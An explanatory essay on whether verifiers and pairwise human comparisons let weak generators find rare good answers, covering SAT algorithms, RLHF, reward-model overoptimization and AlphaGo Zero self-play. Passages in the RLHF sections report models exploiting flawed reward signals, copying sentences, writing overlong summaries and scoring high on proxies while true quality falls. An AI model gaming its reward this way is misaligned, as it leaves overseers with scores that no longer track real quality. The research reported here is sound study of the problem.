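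An unreliable judge of unfinished answers would still be very useful. Suppose that it is right 90% of the time, that its errors are independent, even when the searcher starts again, and that the formula has one solution. All 100 of its judgments are right with probability 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. The ordinary verifier catches every failure at the end, so the searcher can try again until it accepts. This reduces the number of proposals from about 10^30 to about 38,000. The reduction depends heavily on the errors being independent, since a judge that made the same mistake every time would never lead the searcher to the solution.

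### A random walk that uses the failed clause

A SAT verifier can give some partial feedback without extra computation, because it can report which clause failed. Steinhardt similarly suggested that people can mark which part of a plan they object to. *A Probabilistic Algorithm for k-SAT Based on Limited Local Search and Restart* (Schöning, 2002) showed how much this kind of feedback helps with 3-SAT, the NP-complete version of SAT in which every clause has at most three variables, each plain or negated.

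Each run starts from a random assignment and then repeats one step up to 3n times. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it picks a clause that fails, picks one of that clause's three variables at random, and flips the variable's value. If 3n flips don't produce a solution, the algorithm starts again from a new random assignment.

To see why this helps, fix one solution and count the variables on which the current assignment differs from it. In a failed clause, at least one of the three variables must have the wrong value, since the solution satisfies that clause. A random flip therefore moves closer to the solution with probability at least 1/3, and otherwise moves one step further away. Let r be the chance of ever getting one step closer than now, taking the probability as exactly 1/3. Either the next flip does it, or the next flip goes the wrong way and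 the walk has to make up two steps:

r = 1/3 + (2/3)r².

The solutions are r = 1 and r = 1/2. Because the walk drifts away from the satisfying assignment, 1/2 is the right one, and a walk that starts with j wrong variables reaches that assignment with probability (1/2)^j. In a random starting assignment, each variable is equally likely to be right, which contributes a factor of 1, or wrong, which contributes a factor of 1/2. The average factor per variable is 3/4, so a run succeeds with probability about (3/4)^n. Schöning proves that stopping after 3n flips reduces this probability by at most a third.

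The walk needs far fewer runs because it can recover from wrong flips. *Note's on Schöning's Algorithm for 3‐SAT* (2007) starts with a simpler analysis that counts only the runs in which every flip is right. Each variable then multiplies the chance of success by 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, so 100 variables take about 4 × 10^17 runs. Including the runs that go wrong and recover lowers this to (4/3)^100, or about 3 × 10^12, compared with about 10^30 for trying every assignment.

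The generator has gone from 100 bits of selection to 41.5. At 100,000 runs a second, a thousand processor cores would finish within about half a day on average. For 200 variables, the guaranteed upper limit on the average time is nearly five billion years.

The walk's efficiency depends heavily on the length of the clauses. With two variables per clause, each flip is right at least half the time, so the equation becomes r = 1/2 + r²/2, whose only solution is r = 1. The walk therefore always arrives eventually, and Christos Papadimitriou had already shown that it takes on the order of n² flips. The same generator with the same kind of verifier is efficient for clauses of two variables, but for clauses of three the best known guarantee is exponential. With k variables per clause, the number of runs grows as (2(k − 1)/k)^n, which gets close to 2^n as k grows, because a failed clause with more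 variables gives less information about which one to flip.

Steinhardt's claim allowed for "some amount of engineering work". For the worst cases of 3-SAT, such work reduced the guaranteed time, ignoring polynomial factors, from 2^n to 1.618^n, then to 1.362^n and Schöning's 1.333^n. An extension that Schöning cites reached 1.3303^n. At 100 variables, these bounds fall from 100 bits to 69, 45, 41.5 and 41.2. The total improvement is a factor of more than 10^17, but every bound is exponential.

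### How good a fast generator can be

Many of the best exact algorithms for NP-complete problems, like Schöning's, pair a fast generator that rarely succeeds with a verifier that detects success. Paturi and Pudlák (2010), in *On the Complexity of Circuit Satisfiability*, asked how high the success probability of such a generator can be. They studied circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates instead of formulas, where the problem is to decide whether some setting of a circuit's n inputs makes it output 1.

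Suppose that a fast solver succeeds on every satisfiable circuit with probability at least 2^(−αn), where α is below 1. Coin flipping corresponds to α = 1. Their Exponential Amplification Lemma turns this solver into a better one, by applying it to itself:

- Fix the circuit and treat the solver's random bits as inputs. The solver's computation is now a circuit too, and it is satisfiable exactly when the original was.
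- The new circuit has more inputs, but at least a 2^(−αn) share of their settings satisfies it. Because solutions are this common, a random restriction to about αn free inputs will keep at least one of them with probability of at least 1/4.
- Run the solver on the restricted circuit. It has about αn inputs instead of n, so the solver succeeds with probability of about 2^(−α²n).

If n is 100 and α is 1/2, the success probability rises from 2^-50 to about 2^-25. If the original solver's size grows as m², where m is the length of the circuit's description, the new solver's size grows as roughly m⁴. Using the extra factor of m² for repeated sampling would only have multiplied the success probability by m². Applying the lemma a second time raises the probability to about one in 76, at a size of roughly m^16. These solvers are far too large to build, but the lemma is useful for showing what can't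 exist. If any solver of polynomial size beat coin flipping by a constant factor in the exponent, repeated amplification would give circuits of size about 2^(n^μ), with μ below 1, that solve satisfiability exactly for circuits of polynomial size. Theorists consider that very unlikely. If they are right, no fast generator does much better than coin flipping on the hardest circuits.

Paturi and Pudlák's theorem bears on Steinhardt's hope that a lot of computation done once, in training, will let a model find answers afterwards with little computation. The theorem covers solvers with anything built into them, including a trained neural network of polynomial size, however much computation its training took. But it applies only to the hardest circuits, and a network may do well on all the circuits anyone cares about.

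The lemma doesn't carry over to 3-SAT, where Schöning's walk does beat coin flipping. In *Nondeterministic Direct Product Reductions and the Success Probability of SAT Solvers*, Drucker proved a weaker limit that does apply to 3-SAT. If a fast randomised algorithm solved every satisfiable 3-SAT formula of description length N with probability at least 2^(−N^γ), for some γ below 1, then NP would lie inside a class called coNP/poly, which theorists also doubt. Roughly, this would mean that unsatisfiable formulas also have short, checkable proofs, given some fixed advice for each formula length.

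Generating and testing candidates is also not always the best way to use a fast verifier. A Hamiltonian path visits every point of a network exactly once. For a network of n points, Paturi and Pudlák knew of no fast generator that finds such a path with probability much above 1/n!, which for 20 points is one in 2.4 × 10^18. A method from the 1960s that builds up a table of partial paths takes about n²·2^n steps, or 420 million for 20 points. It is faster because it reuses work across candidates, which is impossible when each candidate is generated independently.

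### Levin's universal search

In the early 1970s Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Cook, described a solver that needs only a verifier. It runs every possible program at once, giving a program of L bits a 2^-L share of the computing time. The verifier checks each candidate the programs output, and the search ends when one passes.

If some L-bit program finds a solution in time t, Levin's search will find one in about 2^L times t plus the time for checking. The factor 2^L depends on the program and not on the size of the problem, so as problems grow, the search is as fast as the best program, up to a constant factor. If P = NP, then Levin's search, which has been known for half a century, finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time.

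In this sense a verifier alone is enough for an optimal solver. But even for a solver of only 100 bytes, or 800 bits, the constant is about 10^240. Levin's search repeatedly samples programs to find the solver, instead of sampling answers, and this is as inefficient as any black-box search. People who write algorithms, and training methods that adjust a network step by step, can do vastly better because they use information from programs that almost work.

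### Missing information and missing computation

Steinhardt thought P versus NP was a poor analogy for the disagreement. He said Habryka's worry was statistical, about getting any signal from a judge who almost always says no, whereas P versus NP is about computation.

A searcher with a SAT formula has all the necessary information, because the formula determines which assignments are solutions. With unlimited computing power, the searcher could find one without asking anyone. Habryka's judge has no written criterion, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal which plans the judge will approve. His 100,000 years of judging were spent gathering that information.

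But Steinhardt's proposal to train a neural network to imitate the judge turns the first problem into the second. If the training works perfectly, the network is a circuit that takes a plan and outputs approval or disapproval, and finding a plan that it approves is circuit satisfiability. So solving the statistical problem still leaves a computational one, which Habryka was right to raise.

How hard that problem is depends on the network. A network can compute SHA-256, and then finding an input it approves may be as hard as reversing a hash. For the networks people train in practice, researchers routinely find high-scoring inputs by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest, though the judge might not rate those inputs as highly as the network does. So the theory shows that hard cases probably exist, but not that training on human judgments would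 produce one.

### Hard cases and typical cases

Steinhardt also replied that intuitions from P versus NP had misled people about machine learning. Choosing the weights of a neural network to fit its data is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved this in 1988 for networks with only three neurons. Someone who used the result to predict how neural networks would perform would have expected them to fail.

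He is right that NP-hardness is a poor predictor of how hard a problem will be in practice. If P and NP differ, it rules out a fast algorithm that works on every instance, but the instances in the proofs are often contrived. People who train neural networks can use more neurons than the task needs, and they accept a good fit instead of the best one.

Complexity theorists have made the same mistake outside machine learning. The travelling salesperson problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Wigderson told readers in 2009 that no computer they could buy would solve it "even for moderate-sized data like a 100-city map". Bill Cook of the University of Waterloo and his colleagues have since found the shortest walking tour of 49,687 British pubs and proved that no shorter tour exists. There are about 3 × 10^211,761 possible tours, so picking the best one takes about 700,000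 bits of selection, seven times the upper end of Steinhardt's guess for good plans. The number of bits predicts how much computation a black-box search needs, but it is a poor guide to how hard a problem is when its structure is open to inspection.

Programs for SAT have improved in the same way, and engineers now use them to verify chips and software. They often solve practical problems with tens of thousands of variables and millions of clauses. Most of them learn from contradictions. In the formula at the start of this section, such a program might try x = true, find that two clauses then force z to be both true and false, and add a new clause, "not x". This rules out all four assignments in which x is true. In a larger formula, a learned clause with 20 variables rules out about one in a million assignments, however many variables the formula has, whereas a failed guess at a hash rules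 out only one candidate.

Solvers still fail on many formulas. In the main track of the annual SAT Competition, each program has had 5,000 seconds per formula in recent years, and the winners have left dozens of about 400 formulas unsolved. The organisers choose formulas hard enough to separate the programs, so these results exaggerate how often solvers fail in ordinary use. Solvers also fail on some problems that are trivial for people. As Zirui Wang noted in a comment on a 2019 blog post by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, the best solvers are very slow on the pigeonhole principle, the fact that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes.

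Aaronson (2019), in *NP-complete Problems and Physics*, wrote that for every practical person who finds it obvious that P ≠ NP "in real life", he meets another who finds the opposite obvious, often because SAT solvers work so well. He asks the latter why they aren't rich from mining Bitcoin. Another commenter objected that a Bitcoin hash turns into a formula with a few million clauses, so even an algorithm that took n³ steps would struggle. But three million cubed is 2.7 × 10^19 steps, far fewer than the 6 × 10^23 or so hashes the Bitcoin network now computes per block, and each hash takes many steps. Unless each of its steps required a great deal of computation, such an algorithm would be worth a fortune, and there is no sign that anyone has one.

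The disputants needed a theory of typical cases. A problem is hard on average if some efficient method generates random instances of it and no fast algorithm solves nearly all of them. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on the answers to P versus NP and to questions about average-case hardness.

| World | What is true there | What becomes of the claim |
|---|---|---|
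| Algorithmica | P = NP, or randomised algorithms do nearly as well | True of every problem with a fast check, if the algorithms are practical |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but nobody can generate them efficiently | True of typical instances, including typical hashes |
| Pessiland | People can generate hard instances, but not together with their solutions | False of some typical problems, though hashes are reversible |
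| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | False of reversing hashes |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists, so strangers can exchange secrets over an open line | False of reversing hashes and of breaking public keys |

Most researchers think we live in Cryptomania. A general version of Steinhardt's claim, that typical problems are easy if you can check their answers, would require a world like Heuristica. But his narrower claim about machine-learning problems could be true in any of the five worlds. Cryptomania requires that some ways of generating problems produce hard ones, but designing a drug or planning a factory could still be either easy or hard.

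The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) uses the name "Optiland" for the present situation, in which AI and other advances deliver most of the benefits of P = NP while codes remain unbroken. If that description is fair, intuitions from P versus NP have been a poor guide to neural networks and route-finding but a good guide to cryptography. The practical successes have come on problems where a failed attempt gives some information about where to look next.

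### What a proof would leave undecided

In late November 2026, The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described P versus NP as unsolved. Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proofs that week about a mathematical "cousin" of the problem. The cousin is apparently an almost 50-year-old question from algebraic complexity theory, which studies how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a polynomial.

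The same article reports that Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back major results in cryptography. He cited several reliable sources but named none in the article, so his claim is hard to assess. RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* says there is no public confirmation that any model has broken a widely used cipher. Most computer scientists still expect that P ≠ NP.

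Researchers are a long way from proving P ≠ NP by the older methods. The conjecture is that no fixed power of m steps is enough to solve satisfiability, where m is the length of the formula, however much memory the machine has. Paturi and Pudlák mention a weaker result, that a machine with very little memory can't solve it in m^1.801 steps. Aaronson wrote that even an algorithm that solves circuit satisfiability in 1.99^n steps, where n is the number of inputs, would be revolutionary.

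A proof that P = NP might change little in practice. It could show that a polynomial-time algorithm exists without providing one, or the algorithm it provides could be too slow to use. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps on a formula with n variables would be slower than trying every assignment until the formula had about 1,000 variables, when both would take around 10^300 steps. Nicky Mouha, a cryptographer formerly at the US standards agency NIST, told Axios that almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice".

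A proof that P ≠ NP would show that every polynomial-time algorithm for SAT fails on infinitely many formulas, but we could still live in Heuristica, where nobody ever encounters those formulas. Aaronson points out in *P vs. NP for Dummies* that the formal question is about algorithms that are always correct and use no randomness. For many applications, he says, a different definition of "fast" would be better, such as one that requires success only on most inputs.

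Both proofs would also concern infinite families of problems, whereas Raemon's example, a plan to cure cancer, was a single problem. Wigderson notes that scientists and engineers typically face single problems, though he thinks many of these belong to larger families. For any one fixed problem, there is always a very fast program that prints the right answer, and the difficulty is finding that program. How long that takes for a particular disease depends on what researchers can learn from the treatments that fail, not on P versus NP.

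## Teaching a simulated robot a backflip from human comparisons

A smaller version of the combination lock has four wheels of ten digits. A thief may need 10,000 trials if the lock is silent, but at most 40 if each wheel clicks at its correct digit. If the lock is silent, the thief could instead get help from a friend who can tell which of two combinations has more correct digits, or that they have equally many. The thief leaves three wheels alone and asks about 0 and 1 on the fourth, then 2 and 3, and so on, until the friend picks one, which must be the correct digit. This takes at most five questions per wheel, or 20 in all, and the friend never needs to see the lock open.

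In Steinhardt's main example, which works similarly, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from people's choices between pairs of video clips. The judges chose the attempt that looked more like a backflip, which they could do long before the robot managed one. Steinhardt conceded that if the only signal were whether an attempt succeeded, Habryka's argument about rare approvals would apply and learning would be "pretty hard".

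### How the training works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train AI systems on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it or write a formula for it. Their backflipping robot, Hopper, is a single jointed leg in a physics simulator. One neural network, the policy, controls the leg and plays the part of the generator. A second network, the reward model, predicts what people will like. Three processes run at the same time:

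- The policy moves the robot, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
- The software picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the robot's movements. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
- Ordinary supervised learning fits the reward model to all the choices people have made so far.

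The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip, and the sum of these numbers is the clip's total, R. The method assumes that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly predict the winner of a game from the difference between two players' ratings. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it assigns high probabilities to the choices people made. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, the researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

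The researchers trained several reward models and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This was a crude way to find informative comparisons, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Meanwhile, the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). If the clips averaged a second and a half, the person watched about 45 minutes of footage, or roughly 1% of the total, and the reward model scored the rest. So the method replaces most of the slow human judging with a fast imitation of it. Even if each comparison had taken ten hours, the judging would have taken about a year of continuous work instead of Habryka's 100,000 years.

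### Why comparisons cost less

A yes-or-no check carries almost no information when the answer is nearly always "no". When a person chooses the better of two failed attempts, either could be chosen, so the choice can carry up to one bit even if no attempt has ever succeeded. If 10% of the answers are random, the limit falls to about 0.7 bits per choice, so 900 choices can carry at most about 640 bits, which is still far more than 900 rejections would carry.

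The extra information comes from the judge's ability to rank failures. Under a pass/fail test, any two failures tie. Christiano and colleagues had a mild form of this problem in Atari games. They sometimes replaced the person with a program that picked whichever clip had scored more points. In games where points are rare, both clips often scored zero, so the result was a tie. The method still worked because ties never made up a large majority of the answers.

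The racing game Enduro is the best evidence in the paper for Steinhardt's argument. A player has to overtake other cars, which a beginner pressing buttons at random rarely manages. A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had trouble learning the game from its score, and so did the comparison method when the program supplied the choices. The method outperformed A3C when the choices came from human judges, who tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. Another algorithm, DQN, did about as well as the method with human judges using only the game's score, so Enduro was hard for some algorithms but not impossible to learn that way.

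Across seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons usually did as well as agents trained on the same number from the program, or slightly worse. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

The Enduro result supports Habryka's reply that ranking the failures changes the problem. The learning method was the same in both cases, but the judge's feedback included information missing from the score. Steinhardt thought practical problems usually allow such rankings, and that an argument that ignored them would imply that machine learning in general is impossible. Habryka said he had never claimed that. He thought more detailed feedback on *why* a plan fails would help further, but doubted that anyone would work out how to give it.

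I think Steinhardt is right about backflips, but a backflip is a very favourable case. OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward formula for it by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. The formula mostly rewards backward rotation, with a bonus for height. Half a rotation is visibly closer to a flip than none, and a slightly stronger push usually produces slightly more rotation. It is much less obvious how to rank two cancer plans that both fail. Steinhardt also didn't estimate how often an untrained robot does a backflip by luck, so we can't tell how many bits of selection the comparisons replaced.

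### Rewards that come only at the end

As an extreme case without a ranking, suppose an environment has H steps with two buttons at each step, and gives a reward only if the player presses the right button every time. All failed attempts score zero, so comparing their scores doesn't help. A player who presses at random succeeds with probability 2^-H, so the first reward takes 2^H attempts on average, or about 8.6 billion when H is 33.

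This is a pure case of the sparse-reward problem. The techniques that made Steinhardt optimistic about the problem need information beyond the reward, which can come from several sources.

Useful feedback can come from what the player sees. Suppose each right press opens a door to a new room, while each wrong press sends the player back to the start. The score stays at zero until the end, but a player who remembers the way to the furthest room needs at most one wrong press per room. With 33 rooms, that is at most 34 attempts instead of billions. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues used a version of this idea in 2019 in a program called Go-Explore. It stores the places it has reached, returns to promising ones and explores from there. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, DeepMind's DQN agent had scored zero in 2015. Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points without any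 knowledge specific to the game, though it relied on reloading saved positions, which is hard to do in a clinical trial.

Remembering rooms stops helping if wrong presses also open new rooms. There are then 2^33 final rooms, and an explorer that looks for novelty will find it everywhere. Reversing a hash function is hard for the same reason.

A better generator is another source of information. If examples or earlier training have taught the player to press the right button 90% of the time, it has a 3.1% chance of making 33 right presses in a row, and the first reward takes about 32 attempts. At 99% per step, most attempts succeed. The task and its reward are the same in each case, so we can infer little about difficulty from how sparse a reward is unless we also know how good the generator is at the start.

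### Rewards that point the wrong way

A graded signal can also be worse than none. For example, suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor and takes ten steps per attempt. It gains one point for each step left and loses one for each step right, but ten steps right lead to a prize worth 1,000 points. A robot that moves at random finds the prize about once in 1,024 attempts. A robot that learns from its first few dozen attempts will probably learn to go left, because it is unlikely to have reached the prize in any of them. Once it goes left 90% of the time, its chance of finding the prize on each attempt is one in ten billion, which is as rare as the good plans in Steinhardt's first comment.

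In a similar test published in 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze where the direct route towards the exit runs into dead ends. When they selected the robots that finished closest to the exit, 3 of 40 runs solved the maze, compared with 39 of 40 when they ignored the exit and selected robots that finished somewhere new.

To rank failed plans usefully, a judge needs some idea of the route to a good one. A human judge who knows the maze could prefer the robot that has started on the detour. A judge who goes by distance to the goal would steer the robot into the dead end, even if the comparisons were perfectly consistent.

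### From robots to language models

The method used in the 2017 experiments became one of the main ways of training language models. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early attempt, in which teaching a model to summarise took 60,000 human labels, compared with 900 for the backflip. OpenAI had asked the labellers only to ensure accuracy, so they preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the original, and the model learned to copy.

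In OpenAI's later *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a model trained with human feedback outperformed one trained only on examples, even though it had 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) and the other had 12 billion. But the labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models ended up writing the longest ones the rules allowed.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, describes the sequence that has since become standard. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers, then fit a reward model to people's comparisons, then apply reinforcement learning. With a newer method, direct preference optimisation, they skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some developers have AI systems make many of the comparisons, using principles that people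 wrote.

This supports Steinhardt's prediction that the techniques would keep improving. But a pretrained language model that has also been trained on examples can usually write a passable summary before it is trained on human comparisons. Making fairly common good answers more common is much easier than finding a good plan that is one in ten billion.

### Pushing a reward model too hard

A reward model takes little effort to use because it replaces the human judge, but it sometimes gives bad answers high scores. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, including these bad ones.

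*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a generator with only three possible answers to illustrate the problem. The generator gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The three answers have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature. If only the third answer has this feature, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

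Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Before training, the average true quality is 0.74. With λ = 0.1, the first answer replaces the second as the most likely, and average true quality rises to 0.82. With λ = 0.02, the generator gives the third, overrated answer 86% of the time, and average true quality falls to 0.47, even though the average score keeps rising. The overrated answer is at first too rare to matter, but a search powerful enough to find rare good answers will also find rare overrated ones.

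Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against those smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

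They measured how far optimisation had moved the model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the answers are distributed as before and grows as they become less typical of the original model. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the true reward, relative to its starting level, closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

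where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and the method of optimisation. The first formula rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β. At that point d has doubled since the peak, so the KL divergence has quadrupled.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the true reward peaks when one picks the best of 400 answers, where the KL divergence is about 5. The formula then predicts that picking the best of 1.3 billion, where the divergence is about 20, is no better than picking an answer at random. That is 30 bits of selection, slightly less than the 33 that Steinhardt thought existing techniques could easily supply. The real experiments stopped at 60,000 answers, or 16 bits. Still, the researchers chose the formula after seeing results only up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results beyond that.

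Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. The backflip needed fewer than half that many, another sign that it was easy to judge.

Random errors in the scores can't easily explain why the true reward falls. If the quality of answers is normally distributed, and each score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then higher-scoring answers are still better on average, just by less than their scores suggest. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may also give high scores to answers that are far too long.

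Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model but still has the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods of this kind, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the true reward. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions against treating the decline as inevitable, since true performance can improve, stay the same or worsen as the score rises, depending on the data and the method.

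Training on a bad enough proxy may bring no improvement. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, that reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed around zero. The proxy was much cruder than a reward fitted to people's judgments, so the result is better evidence about carelessly designed proxies than about Steinhardt's proposal.

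### How much the comparisons can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much true reward a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and reveal nothing about any others. The searcher can therefore do no better than to pick the best of 2M draws, so the average gain over a random answer is at most

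σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)).

This limit assumes the most favorable case, in which every answer is relevant to the question and the searcher can move any distance from the original generator. It is 3.9σ for 900 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 333 times as many comparisons raise it by only a third.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, training smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward they could reach grew in line with √(ln M), which accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no errors. For the smallest reward models, ln M fitted nearly as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. They left tests with human judges to future work.

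If answer quality follows a bell curve, only one answer in ten billion is at least 6.4σ better than average. Under their limit, a searcher needs at least 300 million comparisons to expect a gain that large. At Steinhardt's original figure of ten hours each, those comparisons would take about 350,000 years, so under these assumptions Habryka was right to doubt that ranking would yield 33 bits in a reasonable time.

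However, the model's assumptions make the problem harder than the robot's. The model assumes each answer's quality is independent of the rest, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third, as with guesses at the input to a hash. It also assumes the pairs to compare are chosen in advance, without using earlier results. For the robot, similar movements produced similar amounts of rotation, and as it improved, people compared better attempts.

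Christiano and colleagues tested how much the second advantage matters by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, and the results were poor. In the tennis-like game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what winning requires because the comparisons were all between beginners' attempts.

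## Go: training the generator on what it wins

Habryka also used a game to explain his worry about structural failure, though he called the comparison "a bad analogy". He wrote that a Go program might lose 99.999% of its games against an expert AI, but that doesn't mean anyone can distil it into a program that wins half of them. Distilling here means training a neural network to imitate the program's best play, so that it always plays that way. Habryka repeated Steinhardt's number in describing the gap as "only 33 bits". One win in 100,000 is 16.6 bits, but his argument doesn't depend on the number.

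He suspected that a bad generator produces good plans mostly by luck, and that those plans contain no skill that training could extract. If so, the only way to get such plans would be to draw thousands of candidates every time.

Whether he is right depends on why the program wins. If the expert blunders in one game in 100,000 and the program wins only then, the program's moves in those games are no better than in the games it loses, so a network that imitates them will not improve. Suppose instead that the expert never blunders, and the program wins only if it happens to choose the better of two moves at each of 17 key points. It will win about one game in 131,000, and the record of that game will contain all 17 right choices. A network that imitates the record could win every time if the same positions came up again. Real experts vary their play, so the network would also have to learn from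 a few examples what makes a move good.

### How self-play gets round the rare win

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human, starting from random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to look ahead, in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search:

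- Each of 1,600 simulations starts from the current position and follows a line of play. At each step it picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average of the estimates that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the network gave the move and N is the number of times simulations have tried it.
- When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages for every move on the way there.
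- After the last simulation, the program favours the moves that the simulations tried most often.

The bonus directs the search towards moves the network rates as probable, but it shrinks with repeated trials. If a probable move turns out badly, the simulations switch to others. The search therefore usually selects much stronger moves than the network would alone.

The program plays both sides of each game this way. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

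(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), p is the network's list of move probabilities, and π is the list the search produced. The first term moves the estimate v toward the result, the second moves p toward π, and the third keeps the network's weights, θ, small. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

Unlike distilling the wins, this method uses the search to provide a better move to imitate at nearly every turn of every game, even for the side that loses, so training does not depend on rare successes. The estimate v evaluates unfinished games. It is unreliable, especially early on, but the search averages many estimates before choosing a move.

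Self-play also keeps the opponents matched. Both sides use the same network, so each has a roughly even chance of winning, and the result carries close to one bit however badly they play. A game against Habryka's expert would carry 0.00018 bits. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training, and their results carried up to 4.9 million bits. Against the expert, it would have won about 49 of those games, and the results would have carried fewer than 900 bits in total.

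After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. Earlier versions had started from human games, and Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the new program's strength to no longer being limited by human knowledge. A comparison in the main paper supports this. A network trained on expert games was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-trained program was playing better within a day.

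*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to other games under the name AlphaZero. To learn chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, with 800 simulations per move. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its better generator made up for checking almost 900 times fewer candidates.

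Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber had independently developed the same kind of loop for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They called it expert iteration. In their terms, the search is the expert, and the network is an apprentice that imitates it.

Go suits this method well. The rules determine the best move in every position, so finding it takes only computation, not more information. A program can also simulate future moves exactly with very little computation, whereas nobody can simulate the consequences of a cancer plan that way.

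Even in Go, a program that learns to beat itself may still lose to others. In self-play, each version can beat the last without getting better overall. Silver and colleagues saw no such cycling in AlphaGo Zero, but self-play can also leave weaknesses that other opponents can exploit. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, a superhuman program that also learned by self-play. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

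### The network without its search

The researchers also tested the 40-day network with its search switched off, so that it simply played the move it gave the highest probability. Its Elo rating was 3,055, compared with 5,185 with the search. By the standard Elo formula, its chance of beating the full program was

1 / (1 + 10^(2130/400)),

or about one in 211,000. Nobody measured this rate directly, and the formula may be inaccurate for such large gaps, but it is even lower than the one in Habryka's example. After 40 days of learning to imitate the search, the network alone was still about as hopeless against the full program as Habryka's weak player was against the expert.

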